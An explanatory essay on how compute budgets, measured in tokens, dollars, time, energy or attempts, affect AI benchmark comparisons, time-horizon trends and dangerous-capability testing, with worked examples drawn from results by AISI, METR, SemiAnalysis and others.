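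On another benchmark, larger budgets widened one model's lead over another without changing their order. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) gives results for FrontierML, which the company Induction Labs published in October 2026. Agents get 12 hours on a computer for each of 21 long tasks, and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4, 52.4 and 58.8 at those budgets. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5 with $10 and 29.6 with $200.

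Opus gained about 10 points for every tenfold increase in money and Kimi about 3, so the lead grew from 19.9 points at $10 to 29.2 at $200. Even Kimi with $200 scored well below Opus with $10. Unequal budgets within this range could not have reversed the order, but they could have made the lead look as small as 15.8 points or as large as 33.3. The article gives no margins of error, and the money pays for experiments as well as for model tokens, so this is a broader kind of budget than inference compute. (A different benchmark with the same name, which Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes, has a single 12-hour limit and so can't show the effect of changing it.)

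Rankings on automated machine-learning research can change with the size of the budget. Bespoke Labs, whose AutoResearchExam gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 research tasks, found that rankings change with the length of time over which it scores them. Changing the unit of the budget did not change the leaders in a test by the AI company Prime Intellect, which had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic's Fable and Opus 5 led whether Prime Intellect compared each model's best run at the same number of hours, experiments or output tokens, although it warns that results on this benchmark vary a lot between runs.

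Many leaderboards give one score per model without equalizing the compute used. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, Opus 5.5 has a pass rate of 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, a difference of one task. On the leaderboard's second measure, Astra leads by 73.1% to 71.6%. Opus produced 21.5 million output tokens and Astra 5.1 million, in different harnesses. The leaderboard gives each model's score at only one level of output, so readers can't tell whether Astra would score higher with four times the output or Opus much lower with a quarter of it.

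### How a token cap shortens a time horizon

To measure a trend, testers compare models released months or years apart, usually giving them all the same budget. This makes the comparison consistent, but the same cap can lower a newer model's score much more than an older one's.

To estimate a time horizon, a tester first assigns each task a length h, the time a skilled person would need. The tester then runs the model on every task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A common form is

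P(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/h₅₀)^β)

where h₅₀ is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which P(h) equals 0.8.

A token cap turns some successes into failures, and these are mostly on long tasks, because long tasks take more tokens. The curve then falls earlier and crosses 80% at a shorter length. An invented example shows the size of the effect:

| Task length | Success without a cap | Runs that succeed only after 2.5 million tokens | Success with a 2.5-million cap |
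|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 60% | 50% | 10% |

Without a cap, this model's 80% horizon is 4 hours. With the cap, it is between 1 and 4 hours, or about 1.4 hours if the success rate falls by the same amount each time task length doubles.

Suppose a model released a year earlier had a horizon of 15 minutes, and its successes at that length all used far fewer than 2.5 million tokens, so the cap leaves its horizon unchanged. Without the cap, the horizon grew from 15 minutes to 4 hours in a year, which is four doublings, or one every 3 months. With the cap, it grew to 1.4 hours, which is two and a half doublings, or one every 4.8 months. The tester underestimated the rate of progress even though both models had the same budget.

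### How many tokens does a longer task need?

The size of this effect depends on how fast token needs grow with task length. AISI examined 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and recorded the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each one. The relation fits a power law:

tokens needed = c · h^α

Here c is a constant and the exponent α is roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

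In AISI's rounded examples from the previous section, token use grows faster with task length than this. A thousandfold increase in tokens from a one-minute task to a one-hour task implies an exponent of about 1.7, but the examples are best read as loose orders of magnitude. The fitted exponent may also be too low, because it comes only from tasks that some agent solved. If the longest tasks needed more tokens than the testers allowed, the data don't show how many they needed.

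When the token cap rises from 2.5 million to 50 million, AISI's estimated horizons on its narrow cyber tasks grow by much less than they would if tokens were the only obstacle. In that case, an agent with a cap of B tokens would solve every task up to the length (B/c)^(1/α), so the 20-fold increase would multiply the horizon by 20 at an exponent of 1.0 and by about 72 at 0.7. AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon at the frontier rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, a factor of 7, and its estimate for one recent model rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a factor of 6. Models evidently fail many long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens.

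### How much steeper is the trend at 50 million tokens?

For models released over the year before AISI's analysis, the fitted trend in cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI attributes this to newer models making better use of extra compute. The invented example above produces the same 60% difference only because its newer model attempts tasks long enough for the cap to matter. Both effects may contribute to AISI's result.

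The larger horizon is less certain than the smaller one. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so an estimate of 14 hours is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few of those have timings from human experts. AISI also reported that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

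The frontier horizon of 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens is hard to reconcile with Claude Mythos Preview's results, because that model solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within that budget. The 2-hour figure may describe the fitted trend line rather than the most capable model. It may also be too low because AISI read it off runs that had larger budgets, which can understate what a model does under a real cap. If it is too low, the true difference between the two budgets would be smaller than a factor of 7.

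AISI says the 2.5-million cap understates what models can do, but keeps it for its published trend so that results stay comparable over time and the best models do not simply pass the test. With that cap, it estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The second estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

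Both estimates use a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so the change from 8 to 4.7 months shows that models' capabilities at that budget improved faster than AISI had first estimated. The steeper line at 50 million tokens shows how quickly capabilities improved when models could use twenty times as many tokens. Neither line is the true rate of progress, and anyone who uses one of them in a forecast should state the budget.

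### METR's check of its own budgets

In February 2026, METR published a test in which a larger budget had almost no effect. METR compared its general-purpose harnesses with the developers' own to see whether its harnesses were limiting models' performance. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple loop called ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, with 8 million tokens per run. It ran GPT-5 in METR's Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex, with 16 million tokens per run.

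The developers' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, gave no clear advantage. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

METR then tested whether Claude Code needed more tokens. It plotted an inference scaling curve for each agent, and the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code did not clearly level off before 8 million tokens. METR reran that combination with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon "barely changed".

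If METR's horizons rose with the budget as fast as AISI's did between 2.5 and 50 million tokens, a fourfold increase in budget would have multiplied this model's horizon by about 2.5. One likely reason for the difference is that METR started at 8 million tokens, more than three times AISI's lower cap, and may already have been near the plateau for that model and those tasks. The result covers one model in one harness, and METR gave no exact figure for the rerun. It does not show that 8 million tokens would be enough for a newer model with a longer horizon.

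A rising curve can also mislead. METR's agents received messages with their remaining token count. An agent that knows it has 8 million tokens may use most of them before submitting, in which case the curve rises up to the cap whether or not a higher cap would help. Rerunning the test at a higher cap avoids this problem, but the extra runs cost money.

### Is progress bought with spending?

If a new model does better partly because it uses more inference compute on each task, that kind of progress may not last long. A developer can spread the cost of training over all later uses of a model, but someone has to pay for inference on every task. Once a task costs more with AI than with a person, extra inference compute has little economic use. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent gains are moving AI labour towards that point.

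*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replies that rising costs can have two causes. Models may cost more to run on the same task, or they may be doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Redwood uses the term "inference scaling" only for costs that rise as a fraction of the human cost. A model that costs twice as much to run on a task twice as long is no closer to being too expensive, because the human cost has doubled too.

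The power law makes the disagreement more exact. If the cost of AI grows as h^α and the cost of human work grows in proportion to h, the ratio of the two is

AI cost / human cost ∝ h^(α − 1)

With an exponent of 1, the ratio is the same for tasks of any length. Redwood Research expects models to follow roughly this pattern up to some task length, after which returns get worse and the exponent rises. It suggests that on some easily checked tasks, eight times the compute might only double the horizon, which would mean an exponent of 3. Each doubling of task length would then multiply the ratio by four. On this view, a better model mainly extends the range of task lengths over which the ratio stays low.

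AISI's exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 is consistent with Redwood Research's account, since it implies that relative cost stays level or falls by up to 19% with each doubling of task length. But AISI measured tokens rather than dollars, and it used only the success that took the fewest tokens on each task, which leaves out failed attempts and less efficient successes. It also pooled models of different ages, so the fit can't show whether newer models reach longer tasks at the same relative cost.

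Neither side's evidence settles the matter. The rising cost per task that Ord starts from is compatible with both explanations until someone divides it by the human cost. Redwood Research's charts illustrate the distinction with made-up data, and the essay presents its view of 2025 as a suspicion. It also treats the gold-medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an exception that probably did depend on spending much more relative to human cost. A reader commenting on the essay proposes testing this directly by checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons.

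Comparing successive models on the same tasks is another way to test it, because the human cost is then fixed. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports such figures from MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, but Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. Only the increase is in the direction that worries Ord. Changes in the price per token can produce either result, so these figures do not show how much more or less computing the newer models used.

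The absolute cost of AI work on MirrorCode was still far below the human cost in at least one case. Opus 4.7 rebuilt a set of bioinformatics tools in 14 hours for $251, and the researchers estimated that an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, the run cost about $0.40 to $3 per hour of human work. This figure excludes the cost of failed runs, and the original program may have been in the model's training data. No model solved the largest tasks, and a single run on one of them lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

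METR (2026) proposed a measure that bears on this dispute, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. To find it, a researcher plots performance against total cost for both, including tokens, experiments and human labour, and finds where the curves cross. METR illustrated the method with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If the crossing point moves to larger budgets with each new model, AI is staying cheaper than people over a growing range of work, as Redwood Research expects. METR has so far applied the method only to this task, with preliminary agent runs.

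## In what unit, and by what rule, should budgets be matched?

METR's expenditure horizon compares people with AI agents in dollars, because people don't use tokens. A tester who compares two AI systems has several units to choose from, and the choice can decide which system leads. Suppose the invented models A and B from the first section cost $1 and $3 per million tokens, respectively. With 30 million tokens each, B leads by 49.5% to 44.8%. With $30 each, A can still use 30 million tokens and scores 44.8% again, but B can use only 10 million and scores 40%, so A leads.

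The tester also needs a rule for what to compare, such as the scores two systems reach with the same budget, or the budget each needs to reach the same score.

No unit holds everything equal, so it helps to know how much a mismatch is worth. If a score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in budget, giving a system f times the budget changes its score by

b · log₁₀(f)

In the AISI study, the slope b on FrontierMath was about 12 points per tenfold increase in tokens between 1 and 10 million tokens. At that slope, a 20% budget mismatch changes the score by about 1 point, a twofold mismatch by 3.5 points and a fivefold mismatch by 8. Small errors in a unit therefore matter only when two systems' scores are very close, but several units have errors much larger than 20%.

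### Tokens and arithmetic operations

A token limit keeps the amount of text each system may read and write roughly equal. Testers can count tokens from the record of a run, and the count stays the same when a developer changes its prices. Developers split text into tokens differently, so a page of code might be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,200 for another, but this 20% mismatch will seldom decide a comparison.

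The choice of which tokens to count matters more. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, ran several models on its version of GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Opus 5 took 60. A model rereads the record of its work on every turn, so if both records grow steadily to the same length L, Astra reads about 12L tokens in total and Opus about 30L. A limit on output tokens doesn't count this rereading, while a limit on total tokens stops Opus much earlier in the task.

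Token budgets are harder to match when a model's reasoning is hidden. Some developers charge for all reasoning tokens but show the user only a summary. The tester then has to rely on the developer's token count, and a harness that cuts off visible text does not limit the hidden reasoning.

A token from a large model also takes more computing than a token from a small one, and counting arithmetic operations corrects for this. For each token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter (a number learned in training) that it uses. Many models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, on any one token. The table applies this rule to three open models, with parameter counts from the chip maker NVIDIA.

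| Model | All parameters | Active parameters | Operations per token | Tokens for 10¹⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 10 billion | 9.8 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 74 billion | 1.4 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 140 billion | 0.7 million |

Matching budgets by operations gives gpt-oss-120b almost 14 times as many tokens as Llama 3.3 70B. Operations are a sensible unit for a researcher who wants to know which design makes better use of computing. But the rule of two operations per active parameter per token is only approximate. It omits the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, and it counts low-precision operations the same as high-precision ones, which take more computing time. The bigger obstacle is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose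 the size of their leading models, so outside testers can't match those models by operations.

### Dollars

A dollar limit matches budgets by what a buyer pays. It weights each kind of token by its price, so the tester doesn't have to choose between counting only output tokens and counting all tokens. It can also include costs other than tokens. In a note on metrics of agent ability, METR argues that spending should ideally include every cost of the task, such as the experiments an agent runs, and that comparing agents with people requires a common unit.

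The dollar cost of a run depends heavily on caching. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to OODAloop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis Benchmarks*, text cached from an earlier call costs 90% less to read than ordinary input, and storing it costs 25% more. The 200-turn run from the first section, with a record averaging 50,000 tokens, reads 10 million tokens in total. That would cost $100 without caching. With caching, it costs about $11, with nearly $10 going to rereading the record and just over $1 to storing the final record's 100,000 tokens once. The discount usually applies only while the beginning of the record stays the same, so a harness that keeps rewriting the record can use up a dollar budget several times as fast as one that only adds to it.

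The choice between tokens and dollars can also change which of two models looks more economical. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra used fewer tokens than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for a similar score. But OODAloop reports that Astra's prices were 2.5 times as high, which more than cancelled the saving. A tester who gave both models Sol's dollar budget would leave Astra with too few tokens to repeat its score.

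A price also doesn't show how much computing the buyer gets. To save money, a service batches many users' requests, running them through its chips together. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow down responses for every user, so the cost per token depends on the speed the service promises as well as on its hardware. At 75 tokens per second per user, NVIDIA puts the cost of a million tokens at just over $0.10 on one of its newer systems and $1.56 on an older one. At 150 tokens per second, *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, found up to a fivefold difference in cost per token between NVIDIA and AMD hardware running the same open model. The price also includes the seller's margin, which may be negative while a company is trying to win customers.

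### Hours, energy and attempts

A time limit suits comparisons with people. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that the model, given eight hours on each of several AI research tasks, did about as well as a 24th-percentile human expert does in eight hours. The time budgets match, but the costs probably don't, since a day of an expert's time costs hundreds of dollars and a model's tokens may cost much less.

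A time limit favors faster AI systems, and only part of a system's speed comes from its model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated timings on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Astra scored higher in less time, so their time budgets don't need to be matched. But OpenAI also sped up its Codex harness when it released Astra, and on another benchmark it credits the model and the new harness together with finishing tasks 1.9 times as fast. Astra also has a Fast mode that doubles both speed and price, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so a tester who can pay more can fit about twice as many tokens into the same hour. A harness that starts ten agents at once can fit up to 80 agent-hours into an eight-hour limit.

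Energy is the closest of these units to a physical resource, and the computer benchmarks MLPerf and SPEC have rules for measuring it. But someone who tests a model over the internet can't measure the energy used in the developer's data centre. Even if they could, the result would depend heavily on the chips. According to IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026), which relays NVIDIA's account of its own products, one current system has up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the company's older Hopper chips. If FrontierMath's slope held over so wide a range, running the same model on the newer system would add 20 points at equal energy. Matching budgets by energy is therefore fair only if the models run on the same hardware under a similar load.

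Matching budgets by number of attempts is appropriate when attempts are scarce, as in a contest that accepts a fixed number of entries. But a limit on attempts does not by itself limit how much compute each attempt uses. A system that thinks for 10 million tokens before it answers and one that thinks for 10,000 could use one attempt each.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPx

On 2 November 2026, SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a benchmark whose results can be read in several of these units. Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon*, from a Romanian technology site, reports that it has 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. The model works in a simulated workplace and has to find the relevant files itself. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, tasks have a default limit of eight hours, every field has equal weight, and scores are averaged over three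 single attempts. Averaging makes the score steadier without giving a model extra chances, because one success in three counts as a third. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), from a Turkish software site, reports that each model ran in its developer's own harness where possible. Claude Opus 5.5 used Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra used Codex, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used Antigravity.

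The scores and average costs in the table come from Playtech. The last column divides cost by score.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.4% | $9.80 | $117 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.3% | $12.79 | $175 |

Opus, Astra and Carbon all had an eight-hour limit. Opus and Astra cost within about 5% of each other, but this match is a coincidence, because the costs are averages of what the runs used. Carbon cost less than a third as much. The same time limit does not guarantee the same spending, so testers should report both the limit and the spending.

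Budgets that match in dollars can also differ in tokens. On Snorkel AI's Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 wrote about four times as many output tokens as Astra. If Opus wrote even twice as many on GDPx, it would have achieved its 2.4-point lead there with an equal budget in dollars but double the budget in output tokens. To equalize the tokens, a tester would have to halve Opus's allowance or double Astra's, and doubling Astra's could raise its cost to more than $100 per task.

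This ranking reflects more than budgets. Tamindir reports that SemiAnalysis blames safety filters for lowering the scores of Opus and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and that Astra comes first when those three fields are left out. A larger budget does not help a model with a request that a filter has blocked.

Testers can't correct for unequal budgets with a single conversion rate, such as assuming that Carbon costs a third as much as Astra, because these rates don't carry over from one test to another. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Carbon costs more per task than Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which misprints Astra's name as "GPT 5 Astra". Carbon cost 1.7 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol on GDPx and costs about six times as much on the index.

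### What to compare once the unit is fixed

METR's note lists the main rules and declines to recommend one for every situation. All of them start from a curve s(x), the score s that a system reaches with spending x. For the invented models, with x in millions of tokens, the curves are

s_A(x) = 30 + 10 · log₁₀(x)

s_B(x) = 20 + 20 · log₁₀(x)

The usual rule is to compare scores at a fixed token budget. A scores higher at budgets below 10 million tokens, and B scores higher above that. If both curves of score against budget flatten early, comparing a single point on each is enough. If they keep rising, the result depends on which budget the tester chose.

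The reverse is to compare spending at a fixed score. Solving the two equations for x gives

x_A(s) = 10^((s − 30)/10)

x_B(s) = 10^((s − 20)/20)

| Target score | A needs (million tokens) | B needs (million tokens) | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 3.2 | A, by a factor of 3.2 |
| 40% | 10 | 10 | neither |
| 50% | 100 | 32 | B, by a factor of 3.2 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 100 | B, by a factor of 10 |

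This rule suits a buyer who wants work of a certain quality at the lowest cost. It can't be applied when a system is unable to reach the target at any cost. A may never reach 60%, since the figure of a billion tokens comes from extending A's line well beyond the measured range. METR sees the same weakness in using the rule to track progress, because a new model often reaches scores that earlier models would hardly have reached with any amount of spending, and a measure of cost savings doesn't capture that improvement.

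Comparing systems at their plateaus avoids the need to match budgets exactly, because extra budget makes no difference once both curves are flat. METR followed this rule for its original time horizons. But the curves of A and B have no plateau. Whether a curve looks flat also depends on the scale of the budget axis, so a claim that scores have plateaued means little without a stated slope. A's score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in budget, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, the same curve soon looks level, because going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds 3 points, while going from 100 million to 101 million adds 0.04.

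A tester can also drop the matched budget and look for the best trade-offs between cost and score. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* plots score against cost with a Pareto line, which joins the systems that no other system beats on both. Among the five GDPx models in the table, GPT-6.1 Sol, Carbon and Opus are on that line. Argon is off it because Sol scores higher at a lower cost, and Astra is off it because Carbon and Opus both score higher at a lower cost.

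The Pareto line leaves several candidates, and choosing among them requires a view of what a better score is worth. METR formalizes this as an expenditure-adjusted score. In the simplest version, each point of score is worth v dollars to the user, and

adjusted score = the largest value of s(x) − x/v

with x now in dollars. Let A and B both cost $1 per million tokens this time. If a point is worth $1, the best budget for A is $4.34 and its adjusted score is 32.0. For B they are $8.69 and 30.1, so A is the better choice. If a point is worth $10, the best budgets are ten times as large, the adjusted scores are 42.0 for A and 50.1 for B, and B is better. Real users may also value some points more than others. METR's example is that going from 95% to 100% reliability can matter far more than going from 40% to 45%.

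Comparing each system at one chosen setting can still hide a large difference in spending. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Claude Fable 5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 12 points on an Artificial Analysis index of strategy and operations tasks, but cost $3.48 per task compared with $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That may be all a buyer needs to know, but it does not show what DeepSeek V4 Pro would score with $3.48 per task, which would pay for more than a hundred attempts.

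Cost per success puts cost and score into one number. METR's note describes a version by Erol and colleagues (2025), called cost-of-pass, which is calculated separately for each problem:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that it succeeds

Erol and colleagues calculate the expected cost of getting a correct answer by retrying until an attempt succeeds, assuming that attempts are independent and someone can tell when an answer is correct. For each problem, they compare this with the cost of hiring an expert and take the lowest cost. Averaging these minimums gives the expected cost per problem if every problem went to its cheapest solver.

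It is important to calculate cost per success separately for each problem. Suppose a model solves 12% of a benchmark's tasks every time and never solves the rest. Dividing average cost by average score gives a finite cost per success, but no number of retries would solve the other 88%. GDPx may contain many such tasks, since every model scored zero in law. Its scores also mix pass-or-fail marks with partial credit, as MeNow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains, so the last column of the GDPx table is only a rough cost per success. That column also shows how strongly the measure favours cheap models. GPT-6.1 Sol ranks fourth of the five models by score but first by cost per success, while Opus ranks first by score but fourth by cost per success.

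### Cutting a long run short

These rules need a curve of score against budget, which a tester can measure in two ways. One, which AISI used, is to read the scores at smaller budgets off a single set of long runs. The other is to make separate runs at each budget, which takes more compute. METR points out that the two methods are comparable only if each step of a run depends on what has already happened and not on expectations about what will happen later.

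People plan their work around the time they have. Someone with a week for a job may spend the first day reading and have nothing to show by evening, but would produce something rough if given only a day. An agent that plans ahead should behave similarly if it knows its budget. Cutting its long run short then understates what it can do with a small budget, which makes the curve of performance against budget too steep.

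This could change a ranking. Suppose the curves for A and B come from runs of 100 million tokens, and that B plans its work around that budget while A starts working immediately. If B were told that it had only 1 million tokens, it might score 30% instead of 20%. It would then tie with A at 1 million and lead at every larger budget, so the crossing at 10 million would have come from how the tester measured the curve.

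METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored. The scoring rule matters because an agent scored on its best answer can take risks late in a run, while one scored on its last answer should stop when it is confident. METR does not know how much budget awareness matters in practice. Until someone measures this, a reasonable precaution is to make a few separate runs at the smallest budget of interest and compare them with the curve from the long runs.

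An agent that knows its budget may also be allowed to move it between tasks. A limit of $50 on each of 200 tasks has the same maximum cost as a shared pool of $10,000, but the pool lets the agent save money on easy tasks and spend it on hard ones. METR treats these as different conditions, so scores from the two do not have matched budgets even though the totals are equal.

### A common harness or each developer's own

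Two models with identical limits can get different amounts done because of the harness, the software around them. If every model runs in the same harness, the tester controls the tools, the memory and the rule for stopping. But that harness may suit one model better than another. OpenAI's models, for example, got less done in the same number of minutes in Terminus-2 than in Codex.

Letting each model use its developer's harness avoids this handicap and tests the products that people actually use. But the tester then can't tell how much of a difference comes from the model and how much from the harness. In its Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex cost about 40% less per task than Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. Sol may have needed less computing, or Codex may have made better use of the cache, or both. Separate harnesses can also change what the units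 mean. If one harness retries failed steps or starts helper agents without reporting it, an "attempt" in that harness includes more work than an attempt in the other.

Buntz (2026), in *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*, compares scores from the two developers' own reports. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 82%, in different harnesses. Anthropic also reported 92.1% for Mythos on version 2.1, which Buntz takes as a sign of how sensitive the benchmark is to the harness and the time limit. GPT-5.5 leads by 0.7 points if the first Mythos score is used, and Mythos leads by 9.4 if the second is used. The second comparison is weaker because the benchmark version also changed and GPT-5.5 has no matching result.

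The best available remedy is to test each model in both a common harness and its developer's own, as ARC Prize does for its puzzle benchmark. If the models rank in the same order both times, the choice of harness does not explain the ranking. If the order differs, the tester has learned something about the products but can't yet say which model is better.

### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

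Models tested with the same inference budget can still differ in training compute. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at MIRI, estimated how much inference compute is needed to make up for less training compute. He puts the exchange rate at 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute would need about 25 times as much inference compute to perform equally well.

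He grouped published results by training compute and by tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. That is a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. Both values fall within the range of 1 to 2 that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated.

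The unit also matters here, because the estimate counts tokens rather than operations. A model with ten times the training compute usually has more active parameters, so each of its tokens takes more operations. The exchange rate is therefore probably lower than 1.2 when measured in operations. The groups also contain models of different ages and designs, so training compute may not explain the whole difference.

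The same essay makes a cleaner comparison between two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had nine times the training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench. The exchange rate evidently varies by task, and it stops applying once the smaller model reaches its plateau.

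Whether training compute matters depends on why someone is comparing the models. A buyer can ignore it except as part of the token price. A researcher who wants to know which training method is better should match training compute too, or the effect of extra compute may be mistaken for a better method. A regulator who restricts models by training compute has to consider whether users can make up for less training by spending more tokens. MIRI, for example, has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At an exchange rate of 1.2 to 1.4, a model just under that threshold could match one trained with ten times as much compute on some tasks, if its user spends 14 to 25 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that such thresholds still work but should account for this trade-off.

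### A fixed dollar budget when prices change

A fixed dollar limit buys a different number of tokens from year to year. MIRI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis index falls by a median factor of 73 per year. This estimate is shaky, because other ways of averaging the same data give factors of 27 or 32,000, and an earlier analysis by Epoch found factors from 9 to 900, depending on the benchmark. These figures also combine the effects of cheaper tokens and better models, so they do not measure how many more tokens a dollar buys from any one model.

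Software improvements alone can make the same model much cheaper to run. NVIDIA says that they cut gpt-oss-120b's cost per million tokens from $0.11 to $0.02 in two months. If a seller passed a fivefold saving on to its customers, a $10 limit would buy five times as many tokens, which would add 7 points to model A's score and 14 to model B's even though neither model had changed.

Prices can also rise. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon's introductory prices are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and that both will later double. If SemiAnalysis used the introductory prices, the same GDPx runs would cost about $33 per task after the increase, instead of $16. Under a fixed dollar limit, a doubled price would lose A 3 points and B 6 points.

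A trend measured at a fixed dollar limit therefore combines progress in models with changes in the market. It is the right measure for predicting what $10 will buy next year, but not for judging how fast models are improving. Testers can support both uses by publishing token counts for input, cached input and output, along with the date of the price list, so that readers can work out what an old run would cost at new prices. This does not work for runs that were stopped by a dollar limit. Lower prices would have let them continue, so testers would have to run them again to find out what they would have achieved.

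## What budget should a test for dangerous capabilities use?

A test for dangerous capabilities should use several compute budgets. The largest should be big enough either to show that the score has stopped rising or to match what a plausible attacker would spend, but few tests go that far. The stakes are higher than in a product comparison because the developer uses the result to decide whether to release the model, and anyone who later misuses it could use a larger budget than the developer did.

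### From test score to release decision

Leading developers set capability thresholds in advance. Each threshold describes an ability a model would need to contribute to severe harm, and a model that reaches it needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies these levels to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

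Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, with a lower alert threshold for each to leave a safety buffer. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. The framework treats a model below every critical level as safe enough to deploy because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm.

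That reasoning holds only for the budget tested. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the threshold is a 20% success rate and the score rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis of tokens, the model crosses the threshold at about 14 million. A developer who tests at 10 million would release it without extra safeguards, but one who tests at 20 million would not. The safety buffer is a weak defence against this error, because Google DeepMind meant it to cover progress between rounds of testing, and a test with too small a budget uses up part of it before any progress occurs.

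The thresholds for dangerous capabilities may not specify a budget. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. This definition limits human help but not spending. A model that finds such a vulnerability for $100 would meet it, and so would one that needs $1 million, though the tester would have to spend that much to find out.

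In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra and cyber research workloads were still on hold later that month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, then placed the model at the Critical level. "Cannot rule out" was sensible wording in August, because a test on a limited budget can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

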